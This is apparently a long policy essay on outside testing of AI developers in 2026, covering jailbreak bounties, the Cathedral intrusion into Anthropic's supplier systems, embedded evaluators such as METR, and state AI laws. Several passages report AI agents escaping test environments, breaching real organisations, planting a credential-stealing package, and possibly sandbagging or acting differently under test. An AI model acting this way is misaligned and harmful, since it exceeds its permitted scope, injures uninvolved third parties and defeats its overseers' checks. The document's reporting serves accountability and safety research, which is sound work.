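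OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for some of the most dangerous jailbreaks, but under tighter conditions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a "universal" jailbreak of its safeguards on biological threats, meaning one that works across a wide range of requests. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for similar work. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000. Both companies choose who may take part and require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's participants may say they belong to the programme, but they need the company's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after it has been fixed.

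OpenAI's public safety bounty is open to more people but excludes jailbreaks. It pays mainly for reports of hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets and ways around account restrictions. It may also pay for other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and OpenAI can take a specific step to correct them. Requiring a specific step is convenient for engineers, but it can rule out flaws that need new research to fix, which may be the ones the public most needs to know about.

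The companies have a stronger case for secrecy about these jailbreaks than most software vendors do. Publishing an ordinary flaw after 90 days at least lets users install a patch or switch off the affected feature. If a developer can't fully block a jailbreak that reveals how to make a biological weapon, publishing it helps attackers, and the people at risk can't protect themselves. Publishing the test questions could also be dangerous, because they show which information an attacker should look for.

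This justifies keeping the method secret, but not the fact that the safeguards failed. A participant could safely announce that a universal jailbreak existed, when the company learned of it, and whether the company had stopped it. Anthropic's agreement forbids even that without consent. In its ordinary security policy, Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but it also asks them to wait for written confirmation before revealing that a flaw exists, and sets no deadline for giving it.

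Announcements of this kind would be more useful if companies all rated jailbreaks in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has released the first version of a framework for measuring the severity of jailbreaks that defeat cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. The group's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so these companies have written the scale for rating failures of their own safeguards.

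## Outside tests of AI developers and who may run them

AI developers write the rules for outside tests of their systems and choose who may examine those systems most closely. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up only a few months old, used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's business systems. The two companies then disagreed about whether Cathedral had followed the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty.

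### Cathedral's way in

Cathedral entered through software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales and administration. Its agents took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised by Inc. Russia. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems containing contact details for some customers and partners and basic account records. Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's source code or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run a copy).

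TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the 12 hours exclude a few days in which Cathedral's human researchers tried and failed. Anthropic says they spent those days on its own software before moving to its suppliers' products. If so, Anthropic's own defences held, but an intruder could get around them through its suppliers' products. Several security researchers described the episode as a basic failure in bought-in software rather than a sophisticated AI attack, according to Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic*. Alex Stamos, now security chief at the AI company Cognition, studied the findings and called them serious. He said the whole industry struggles with outside applications connected to company systems, but thought Anthropic could have handled its suppliers better.

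Cathedral reported its findings in early October. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before then, and that it cut off access the same day. It switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the vulnerabilities, and there was no sign that anyone else had exploited them. All this happened within a few weeks, which is fast for a disclosure. Darin Fredde of the security company Ridge Security credited Anthropic for its response, but said the real measure was whether someone independent had verified the fixes.

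### What the bounty rules allowed

UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* calls the testing authorised because Anthropic's bounty programme invites outsiders to look for flaws. But the programme authorises only testing that falls within its terms. The table compares the rules Anthropic published on HackerOne in May 2026 with what is publicly known about the test.

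| Rule of May 2026 | Cathedral's test |
|---|---|
| Exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to prove that it exists | The agents reached several kinds of record; Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum |
| Don't access the content of communications, except by accident | The agents reached Slack messages and meeting transcripts |
| Report any data accessed by accident | Anthropic says Cathedral didn't disclose all of its activity |
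| Tell no third party until Anthropic confirms in writing | Cathedral told the software suppliers, and its report circulated in the US government |

If these rules still applied in October, the second is the hardest for Cathedral to satisfy. Cathedral says it followed normal industry practice, and this defence has some merit. A tester who stops at the first flaw can't show whether it exposes trivial files or discussions of unreleased models, and the company can then call the flaw minor. The rule is also hard to apply to AI agents, because an agent told to look for a way in may open many files before a person sees any of them, and it is unclear whether that counts as an accident.

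The charge of incomplete disclosure should be easier to settle, because someone could compare Cathedral's records of its agents' actions with Anthropic's logs. No independent reviewer has published such a comparison. Anthropic keeps the final say on good faith, so it judges a dispute it is part of. The independent panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed for AI flaws would also be useful here.

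The suppliers' position is different, because Anthropic can't give permission to attack another company's product. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes systems that a third party owns or runs, even under an Anthropic web address, and tells researchers to follow the owner's rules. The May bounty rules don't repeat the exclusion. They offer $100, at Anthropic's discretion, for a flaw that another company fixes with Anthropic's coordination, so researchers could think such reports are welcome. Anthropic accepts a similar limit on its own research. Its principles for flaws found by Claude cover closed-source software only where Anthropic has authorisation to test it.

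Cathedral notified the suppliers, but their names remain secret for security reasons, so the public hasn't heard their side. We don't know whether any of them had agreed to testing. The suppliers gained from it, since many other companies use their products and the same holes might have let intruders into those companies too. But those companies hadn't agreed to the risk, and they can't tell whether they were exposed without knowing the suppliers' names. Companies could avoid part of this problem by including in their supplier contracts a right to have outsiders test their own accounts.

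### Whom Cathedral works for

Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, founded Cathedral. Constantin (2026) reports in *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation* that the company builds offensive and defensive cyber tools for the US military and had raised $160 million by July. Its chief executive, Gavin Kliger, was previously the Pentagon's chief data officer. The investors Marc Andreessen and Shaun Maguire, both earlier supporters of Trump and DOGE, sit on its board. Three federal agencies had recently hired the company, and the administration was working with it to simulate AI-related attacks.

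The story broke hours after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. An unnamed senior official said that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the danger to national security.

Cathedral had obvious reasons to make the finding sound alarming. Like Alfred Hobbs at the Great Exhibition, it was demonstrating a skill that it sells, and the official who amplified the result worked for a government that buys from it. Anthropic confirmed the main facts of the intrusion, but these incentives matter for the claim about national security, which depends on a step that Cathedral didn't demonstrate, from office systems to the models themselves. Still, Anthropic's reassurance about weights and source code doesn't fully answer the worry, because internal messages about unreleased models could help a foreign intelligence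 service.

Within weeks Cathedral had partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* reports that Cathedral's researchers will work beside OpenAI's staff during an internal search for flaws, using OpenAI's models. OpenAI announced the partnership together with the higher bounties described earlier. Kliger said OpenAI was "setting an important example", according to TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*. The partnership lets Cathedral see far more of OpenAI than an outsider could, but a start-up that hopes for more such contracts has a reason to be discreet about its clients' failures.

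### The export order of June 2026

Four months earlier, a much narrower finding had a much larger effect. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past safeguards on Anthropic's newest models. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and concerns about Chinese access to Anthropic's strongest security model panicked the administration. On Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be subject to export controls. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, the order barred customers outside the United States and foreign nationals inside it.

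Anthropic said it had watched a demonstration of the technique, and that the demonstration had turned up only a few minor, already known software flaws. The company brought in a leading bug hunter, who had helped the Defense Department set up its bug bounty programme, to help assess Amazon's concerns. The administration then called the researcher a "radical Democrat". The government later lifted the order.

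The finding reached people with the power to act, which Dragon Sector never managed with Newag's trains, and it got an answer within days. By those standards it was one of the most effective outside findings in this history. But a check is useful only if the response bears some relation to what the finder has shown. Finding a few known, minor flaws proved that the safeguards had gaps, but not that the gaps gave attackers anything they lacked. Establishing that would have required comparing the results with what the same person could do using an ordinary scanner or an unrestricted model.

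Unless the government had evidence that it hasn't published, the order looks disproportionate to the finding. Officials could fairly answer that a demonstration shows only the minimum a technique can do. A more skilled user might have found something much worse, and waiting months to learn whether a foreign state was already doing so would have been risky. But the order addressed the worry about China better than the flaw itself. An American customer could have used the same technique the next day, while a hospital's security team in Canada lost a tool it might have been using for defence.

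In coordinated disclosure, triage normally comes before the remedy, but here the argument over severity was still going on after the government had imposed the controls. Developers may conclude that even a minor report can lose them their foreign customers, which would make them keener on confidentiality agreements. Experts may also decide that assessing a report honestly can make them political targets. Axios describes a broader worry that the government may be creating unwritten rules for AI security research. Bounty programmes, by contrast, have written terms that a finder can read before deciding whether to take part.

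### Intrusions without an intruder

Cathedral's people chose to target Anthropic, whereas the intrusions that became known in July 2026 hit organisations that nobody had chosen to attack.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had used an unknown flaw to break out of a sealed test environment and reach the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (bne IntelliNews, *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, 2026). PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic responded by reviewing more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. A configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Irregular, an outside evaluator, ran the test environments, according to the Office of Rep. Casar's *Oversight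 letter to Anthropic regarding security incidents*.

In one case, the model Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company, but a real business had the same name. The model exploited flaws in that business's systems and gained access to credentials and a database. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked three companies during security tests* adds that a newer, unreleased model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. Anthropic called this encouraging but not conclusive.

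In another case, a model placed a harmful package on PyPI, a public library of ready-made code for programmers, and 15 systems downloaded it in the ordinary course of their work. One belonged to a security company whose scanner installs new packages to check them for malware, and the package sent that company's credentials to a collection point. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler stresses in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that the model did not reach the 15 systems itself or know about them.

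Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but many of the runs may have had no internet access, and those runs can't show what a model would do with it. The UK AI Security Institute found a far higher rate in tests that month, which is another reason not to rely on this one.

Disclosure rules and the laws around them assume a person who knows what she is doing. Guilt under Britain's Computer Misuse Act depends on what the accused knew, and treatment under Anthropic's bounty rules depends on whether the tester's sole purpose was to find and report flaws. If Ruth Beale had been hired to attack a practice company called Norwick and had broken into a real company of that name by mistake, a court could ask what she believed. It is hard to say what the equivalent question would be for Opus 4.7. The people at Anthropic and Irregular didn't intend an intrusion and didn't know at the time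 that one was happening.

Deadlines raise the same difficulty. Belgium, for example, requires a first notice within 24 hours of the flaw's discovery. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from April, and Rescana's *Anthropic Claude Evaluation Misconfiguration Leads to AI-Driven Cybersecurity Incidents* says that the company sent its notices on 27 July, three days after confirming the cases. That was fairly prompt counted from the confirmation, but it was at least 88 days after the earliest intrusion. The record of the model's actions had existed all along, but nobody had checked it for signs of an intrusion. A deadline that runs from when a person learns of the breach therefore rewards an operator for not reading its own logs.

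Putting the duties on whoever runs the agent would make more sense. The operator can seal the test environment, limit the permitted targets, check the records promptly and notify anyone affected, whatever the model "intended". The appeal court took a similar approach in its ruling on Perplexity's browser, looking at the user rather than the tool. The members of Congress who wrote to Anthropic wanted federal rules to prevent a repetition and hearings on the company's culpability. Smaller evaluators may not be able to afford the containment that strict duties would require, while a large developer can. But the organisations that the models broke into had even less say in the matter than Cathedral's suppliers did.

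### Examiners by invitation

Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began to find suspicious records. It had good reason to, since continuing might have harmed more strangers. But the halt also stopped work by outside evaluators. Evaluators who work by invitation have to stop when the developer tells them to, whereas Sony BMG's critics could continue their research because anyone could buy the discs.

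In return, invited evaluators can see much more. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had access like its own employees'. It compared them to examiners that regulators station inside banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four specialise in studying how AI models behave or work inside.

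| | Anthropic's public bug bounty | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Outsiders who accept the rules | Six METR staff | Four organisations |
| What they can examine | Anthropic's systems, from outside | Much of what an employee can see | Whatever the agreed scope covers |
| Who controls publication | The finder must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions | The assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

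METR has the strongest publication terms of the three, because Anthropic gave up its veto. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR published a critical review of an Anthropic risk report five days after the announcement, so it is evidently willing to criticise a developer publicly. The effect of OpenAI's terms depends more on how the company uses them. An assessor can refuse a request for a delay, but may find that hard if it hopes to be invited back.

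Redaction is useful because a report might otherwise reveal a trade secret, a customer's data or an unrepaired flaw. But readers can't judge the missing material, and the passage a company most wants to remove may be the one that would change their minds. Assessors could reduce this problem by stating how much material the company removed, on what grounds, and whether it would have altered their conclusion.

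Comparing METR to a bank examiner overstates METR's power. A bank can't choose its examiner or end the examination, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR has only its reputation and its right to publish. It also works for the public's benefit at both companies, and if one of them stopped cooperating, few organisations would be ready to replace METR there.

Invited examiners and people like Cathedral's researchers can't replace each other. An evaluator hired to study how a model behaves probably wouldn't test the personnel department's salary software, and an intruder who came in through that software could learn little about whether the model had been safely trained. A developer that closed its bounty because it had embedded assessors would lose the people who look in places nobody asked them to check.

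### Who gets the strongest tools

Much of this testing now needs AI, and the strongest models for it come from the companies that outsiders want to test. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, instead giving it to selected partners for defensive work through Project Glasswing. The partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple. HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty, also takes part, according to SecurityBrief UK.

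At first the partners' agreements kept findings confidential, which Anthropic says the partners had asked for. Anthropic relaxed the terms in May. Partners may now say that they are partners and may share findings, tools and code at their own discretion, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Techzine reports that the permitted audiences include other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media and the public, as long as the partner follows responsible disclosure standards. This was an improvement, because finding a flaw in a shared component does little good if only one partner knows about it.

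OpenAI's Daybreak scheme gives trusted security professionals access to the company's advanced cyber models. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for organisations that protect essential services. It also offers Patch the Planet, a programme for people who might never qualify for such access, in which a human engineer reviews every finding before a maintainer sees it. More than 30 open-source projects have joined, including curl and Python. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a first five-day effort found hundreds of issues and led to dozens of accepted patches. OpenAI justified the help by citing research from the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year.

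The case for vetting depends on how much more the best models can do than those already public. In Anthropic's test on patched Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview far outdid the publicly available models. Releasing it to everyone would have given criminals the same help before browser makers could prepare. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls the intrusion at Hugging Face a preview of what a typical attacker will soon be able to do (Brockman, in *The Defender’s Window*). On this view, defenders have a short time to repair as much as they can, and vetting helps keep the best models from attackers during that time.

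But the same gap leaves an independent researcher at a disadvantage. Somebody like Beale might only manage to cause a crash where a Glasswing partner could produce a working exploit, and vendors find crashes easier to dismiss. The partners also include companies whose products most need outside scrutiny. These companies have strong reasons to look for flaws in their own software, but not to publish embarrassing ones. And a researcher who depends on Anthropic's model for her work may hesitate to criticise Anthropic.

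UC Today reports that Opus 4.7 automatically blocks high-risk cybersecurity uses, but that individual professionals with legitimate needs can apply to a Cyber Verification Programme. The programme should suit employees of established security firms, but it may suit students, hobbyists and people who work under pseudonyms much less well. Such people have made some of the discoveries in this history. Vetting also doesn't guarantee loyalty. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, and its researchers' finding still led to the June order.

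Meanwhile, cheaper models are weakening the developers' control. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* says that agents can already run long cyber operations using open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen attacks of this kind. Its technical chief quotes its finding that the attackers used no new weaknesses or special tools (Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*). But the attacks were faster and more persistent than before, and the attackers ran them at low cost with open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

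Honest researchers can download those models too, and may not need anything better to find ordinary mistakes in ordinary software, the kind Cathedral used to get into Anthropic. For such mistakes, withholding a top model from researchers does little to stop criminals who can use the same substitutes. The argument for restriction is stronger for difficult flaws in well-defended products, where the best model still makes a large difference. Even there, the head start helps only to the extent that defenders use it to repair flaws, and Anthropic's backlog of unpatched findings suggests that they are doing so slowly.

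Researchers may come to need money as much as permission. Each Windows exploit in Anthropic's test would be a small expense for a company with Cathedral's funding but a large one for a researcher working alone at home. Subsidies such as OpenAI's could help if some of the money went to independent researchers as well as to the organisations they examine. Longpre and colleagues' idea of letting universities or non-profits vouch for researchers would also fit these schemes, because a developer would no longer decide alone who is equipped to test it.

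## Whether the check could work on highly capable AI

Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic through ordinary mistakes in office software. AI safety researchers worry more that a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, or that it could act on aims its developer never intended, which they call misalignment. To make a developer deal with either problem, an outsider would need the six things that helped against Sony BMG and Volkswagen: access, a repeatable demonstration, somebody responsible, a remedy, an audience that can punish inaction, and protection from retaliation.

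### What outsiders can examine

| Access | What an examiner can do | What stays hidden | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | Ask questions and record the answers | Why the model answers as it does | Anyone with an account, within the terms of service |
| Open weights ("white-box") | Look inside the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards | The training data and the company's internal tests | Anyone who downloads the model |
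| Inside the company | Read internal records and interview staff | Whatever the company withholds | People the company invites |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that questioning a model is not enough to audit it properly. An auditor with the weights can attack the model more effectively, look for the internal causes of its behaviour, and retrain it to see whether safety training has only hidden a dangerous ability. Training data and internal test results would also help the auditor decide where to look.

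*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends outputs-only access as the minimum that an informative audit needs. It works on any model, whatever its internals, and auditors can easily repeat a question many times. They also see the same answers that users would get, and the developer takes fewer risks than it would by giving more access. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because outputs can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous but not that it is unable to, since the examiner may have asked in the wrong way. An outsider with an ordinary account can therefore disprove a developer's safety claim but can't confirm one.

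Most of what researchers know about looking inside models comes from open ones. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), looking inside open models has been most useful for uncovering harmful behaviour and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried this on closed models. The paper treats it as experimental and proposes allowing evaluators more than 20 working days for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) found that outsiders could often see only a model's outputs, and that even this was at the developer's discretion. METR's access at Anthropic now goes well beyond that but still depends on Anthropic's consent.

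The largest gap in this check is models that a company uses but hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. It has no plans to release Model 2. Even models that are released may reach the public late. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in a reply reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. The delay gave defenders time to prepare, but during those months only people Anthropic had chosen could test the models. A misaligned model could do damage inside its developer's own systems before any uninvited outsider knew it existed, whereas Sony BMG's rootkit couldn't harm customers until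 the discs were on sale and anyone could examine them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post summarising it, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

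The reason for judging the models safe matters more than the judgement itself. If they are safe because their capabilities are limited, they will become less safe as they improve, even if nothing else changes.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Withholding such examples is reasonable, since they could show an intruder the gaps in the monitoring. But a reader of the public report would overrate the monitoring, and can correct that view only by trusting METR.

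METR began the work before Anthropic gave up its veto, so Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing and that its comments led only to minor changes, which didn't alter their conclusions. This is good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate criticism, though it could have stopped publication simply by changing its mind.

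A second review, in November, relied much more on hidden evidence. It concerned the risk that AI will speed up its own development by automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks studying the company. They estimated that its models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

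Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

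That could well be true, but the argument is also convenient, since almost any fact about how a company builds its models could help a competitor. OpenAI soon published richer data on its own research, and on a similar measure found only a small increase in its rate of progress. This shows that a developer can publish more than Anthropic did, but not that Anthropic could safely have published as much as OpenAI, since the two companies may be progressing differently and OpenAI chose what to release. METR had at least secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing parts.

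METR's independence also matters more when nobody can repeat its work. It takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. One co-author of the November research received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR disclosed this and now requires researchers in that position to withdraw. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. None of this has visibly softened its conclusions. In its earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk in February.

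### Repeating a result

In principle, a model is easier to test repeatedly than a car. An examiner can ask it the same question thousands of times, and anyone with a copy of an open model can repeat a test on the same weights years later.

Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has warned that safety tests are often hard to reproduce, and that a score can depend on whether the questions are multiple-choice or on the order of the answers. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations.

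Anthropic recommends recording the full set-up so that others can reproduce a test. This works for most findings, but the test questions behind the most dangerous ones aren't safe to publish. For those, a developer could keep the tested version of the model available to a second evaluator, who would repeat the test in private and publish only whether the result held. The public would still have to trust the evaluators, but would not have to rely on a single organisation.

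### Who has to answer for a finding

A case from July 2026 suggests that responsibility for flaws in AI is no clearer than it was for Anderson's infusion pumps, even though only a few companies build the most capable models and each puts its name on them. The security company Wiz reported the same type of flaw in six AI coding assistants. A malicious project could mislead users into approving changes to files that the assistant should not have touched. According to *Policy Pulse*, Amazon and Cursor patched their products and issued CVE labels, Google also fixed its product, and two other companies were still working on it. Anthropic disputed that the behaviour was a vulnerability, although it had added warnings about it nine days before Wiz's report arrived. If developers can't agree on whether a misleading approval box is a flaw, they will find it harder to agree on whether a tendency that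 appears in one conversation in a thousand is a flaw.

A developer can also describe a failure in a way that shifts the blame. When Claude models broke into real organisations during tests, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter. The critic Nathan Calvin included the letter in a list of complaints about the company, and Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled it better. A real configuration error let the models reach the internet, but it doesn't explain why they carried on once they were there.

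Open weights divide responsibility further, because one company may train the model, a stranger may remove its safeguards, and a third party may run it. The original developer chose to release weights from which anyone could make the harmful version, though it will say, often correctly, that it never released that version itself.

### Flaws that no patch removes

Security researchers set publication deadlines to get vendors to patch flaws sooner. For a highly capable AI model, a patch may not be possible, because a dangerous ability is part of what the model has learned and a harmful tendency may have no cause that anyone can locate.

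Spectre and Meltdown are the nearest precedent. These flaws lay in the way most modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next, and they could let one program read another's secrets. Google's Project Zero reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Its usual 90-day disclosure deadline would have expired on 30 August, but the companies agreed to wait until 9 January 2018. The flaws became public on 3 January, after a 216-day embargo, because outsiders had begun to work out why operating systems were being changed in unusual ways.

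Nobody could replace the processors in that time, and the full repair had to wait for new chip designs. But operating-system makers and cloud companies could write software that blocked many of the attacks, although it sometimes slowed computers. The extra months were useful because many engineers had a definite job to finish. The delay was also risky, because several other teams independently found one or both of the flaws before publication.

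By the same reasoning, a deadline for an AI flaw has a different purpose. It can require the developer to reduce the danger by then, but not to repair the flaw completely.

| Flaw | What the developer can do | What a deadline can require |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model has a dangerous ability and a safeguard that fails | Strengthen the filter, limit who may use the model, or withdraw it | One of these by a set date, then a public notice that omits the method |
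| A hosted model has a harmful tendency | Retrain it, supervise it more closely or give it less freedom to act | Tighter limits by a set date, even if nobody knows the cause |
| Released weights have either problem | Warn users and stop distributing copies | A warning, after time for other people to prepare |

The developer of a hosted model can almost always remedy a flaw by switching the model off. But withdrawing it would hurt every customer, including hospitals and security teams that use it well, so a developer will want strong evidence first. A finder who must withhold her method has trouble supplying that evidence in public, and a second evaluator would help most in such cases.

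Nobody can recall released weights, because people who have copied them can keep them. Since users have no patch to install, a finder who published the method for exploiting a flaw would be helping attackers indefinitely. A warning that left out the method would still have some use, as businesses could stop running the model and possible targets could strengthen their defences. A developer that expects outsiders to test its weights on the day of release also has a reason to test them earlier, while it can still keep them private.

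Some failures around a dangerous model are easier to repair. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, it overlooked that those filters weren't running on the platforms where contractors converse with its models to provide feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms. This was a missing control, like a door controller without a password, and an engineer could correct it. A member of the public couldn't have found the gap from an ordinary account, but one of the contractors might have.

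### What the state laws add

An outsider's finding has more effect if an official has to hear about it. Three American states have passed laws that move towards requiring this. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the main duties, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) gives the start date for the Illinois audits.

| State | Incident reports | Other provisions |
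|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | Within 15 days | Published safety frameworks; protection for whistleblowers |
| New York, from January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Published safety frameworks; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

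Requiring large developers to publish a framework helps outsiders directly, because it gives them promises to test. Incident reports help less, because the developer normally decides whether an event qualifies, and researchers often want to report a danger before it has hurt anyone. California does let members of the public report critical incidents to its emergency services office. The fines are small. New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and for such a company a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The embarrassment of a public violation would probably harm the company more than the fine.

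Whistleblower protection covers the insiders whom outsiders most need, because they can see unreleased models and internal tests. But California's protection is for employees who deal with the most serious risks. It wouldn't clearly protect a contractor who noticed a missing filter, and it doesn't protect someone like Ruth Beale, who has never worked for the company. None of the provisions in the table gives an outsider permission to test a model or stops a developer from closing that person's account.

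The Illinois audits come closest to replacing outsiders, since developers must have an auditor from 2028. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, Anderson's objection to certificates applies, because lenient auditors will get more work. Yearly audits are also infrequent for a company that finished three models in about four months. Audits and outside research should work better together, because auditors have to examine what the law lists and will find it hard to ignore a published failure that isn't on the list.

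Governments can already act on such findings, but they have done so erratically. The June export order over Amazon's finding led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline. In July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol with government approval. That day it disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute, which had privileged early access, had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. *Policy Pulse* describes the institute's finding as arguably worse. The cases differ somewhat, because a developer can fix what an early test finds before release. But neither researchers nor developers can predict whether officials will ignore a report or shut down a product because of it.

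### Whether testing is too dangerous

One argument against letting anyone test highly capable AI is that even experts have failed to contain it during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. A student with a rented computer would be less likely to contain the same model than the institute, which had specialist staff and the developer's consent.

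Some tests are dangerous even if they stay contained. If someone tests whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, and it does, that person now has the explanation. Anthropic has temporarily stopped running many tests that connect models to the internet, and it would be odd to encourage amateurs to run tests that the developer has judged too risky.

These are good reasons to restrict particular tests, but they don't support a ban on everything a developer hasn't approved. The 21% figure comes from an agent with no safeguards, an open connection and instructions to attack. Beale's 200 questions about chest pain can't hurt anyone else, however the chatbot answers them. A sensible rule would depend on how much harm a test could do if it went wrong. Anyone could question a released model with its safeguards on, people who run attacking agents would need a sealed environment, and only vetted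 laboratories could test whether a model would help with biological weapons. Criminals would ignore this rule, as they ignore terms of service, but it would discourage fewer honest people than a ban would.

The first reason to involve outsiders is that developers are often mistaken about themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that when the company searched for intrusions by its models and found three, it had missed a set of records. This was an honest error, and it came to light in August because staff were assembling material for an outside organisation, METR, to read. They found a fourth intrusion, dating from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

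The public knows about the fourth intrusion and the missing filter because Anthropic disclosed them. That counts in the company's favour, but outsiders cannot tell what less forthcoming developers have found, or what problems every developer has missed. Without independent testing, people would have to trust each developer's claims that its systems are safe and that it checked them carefully.

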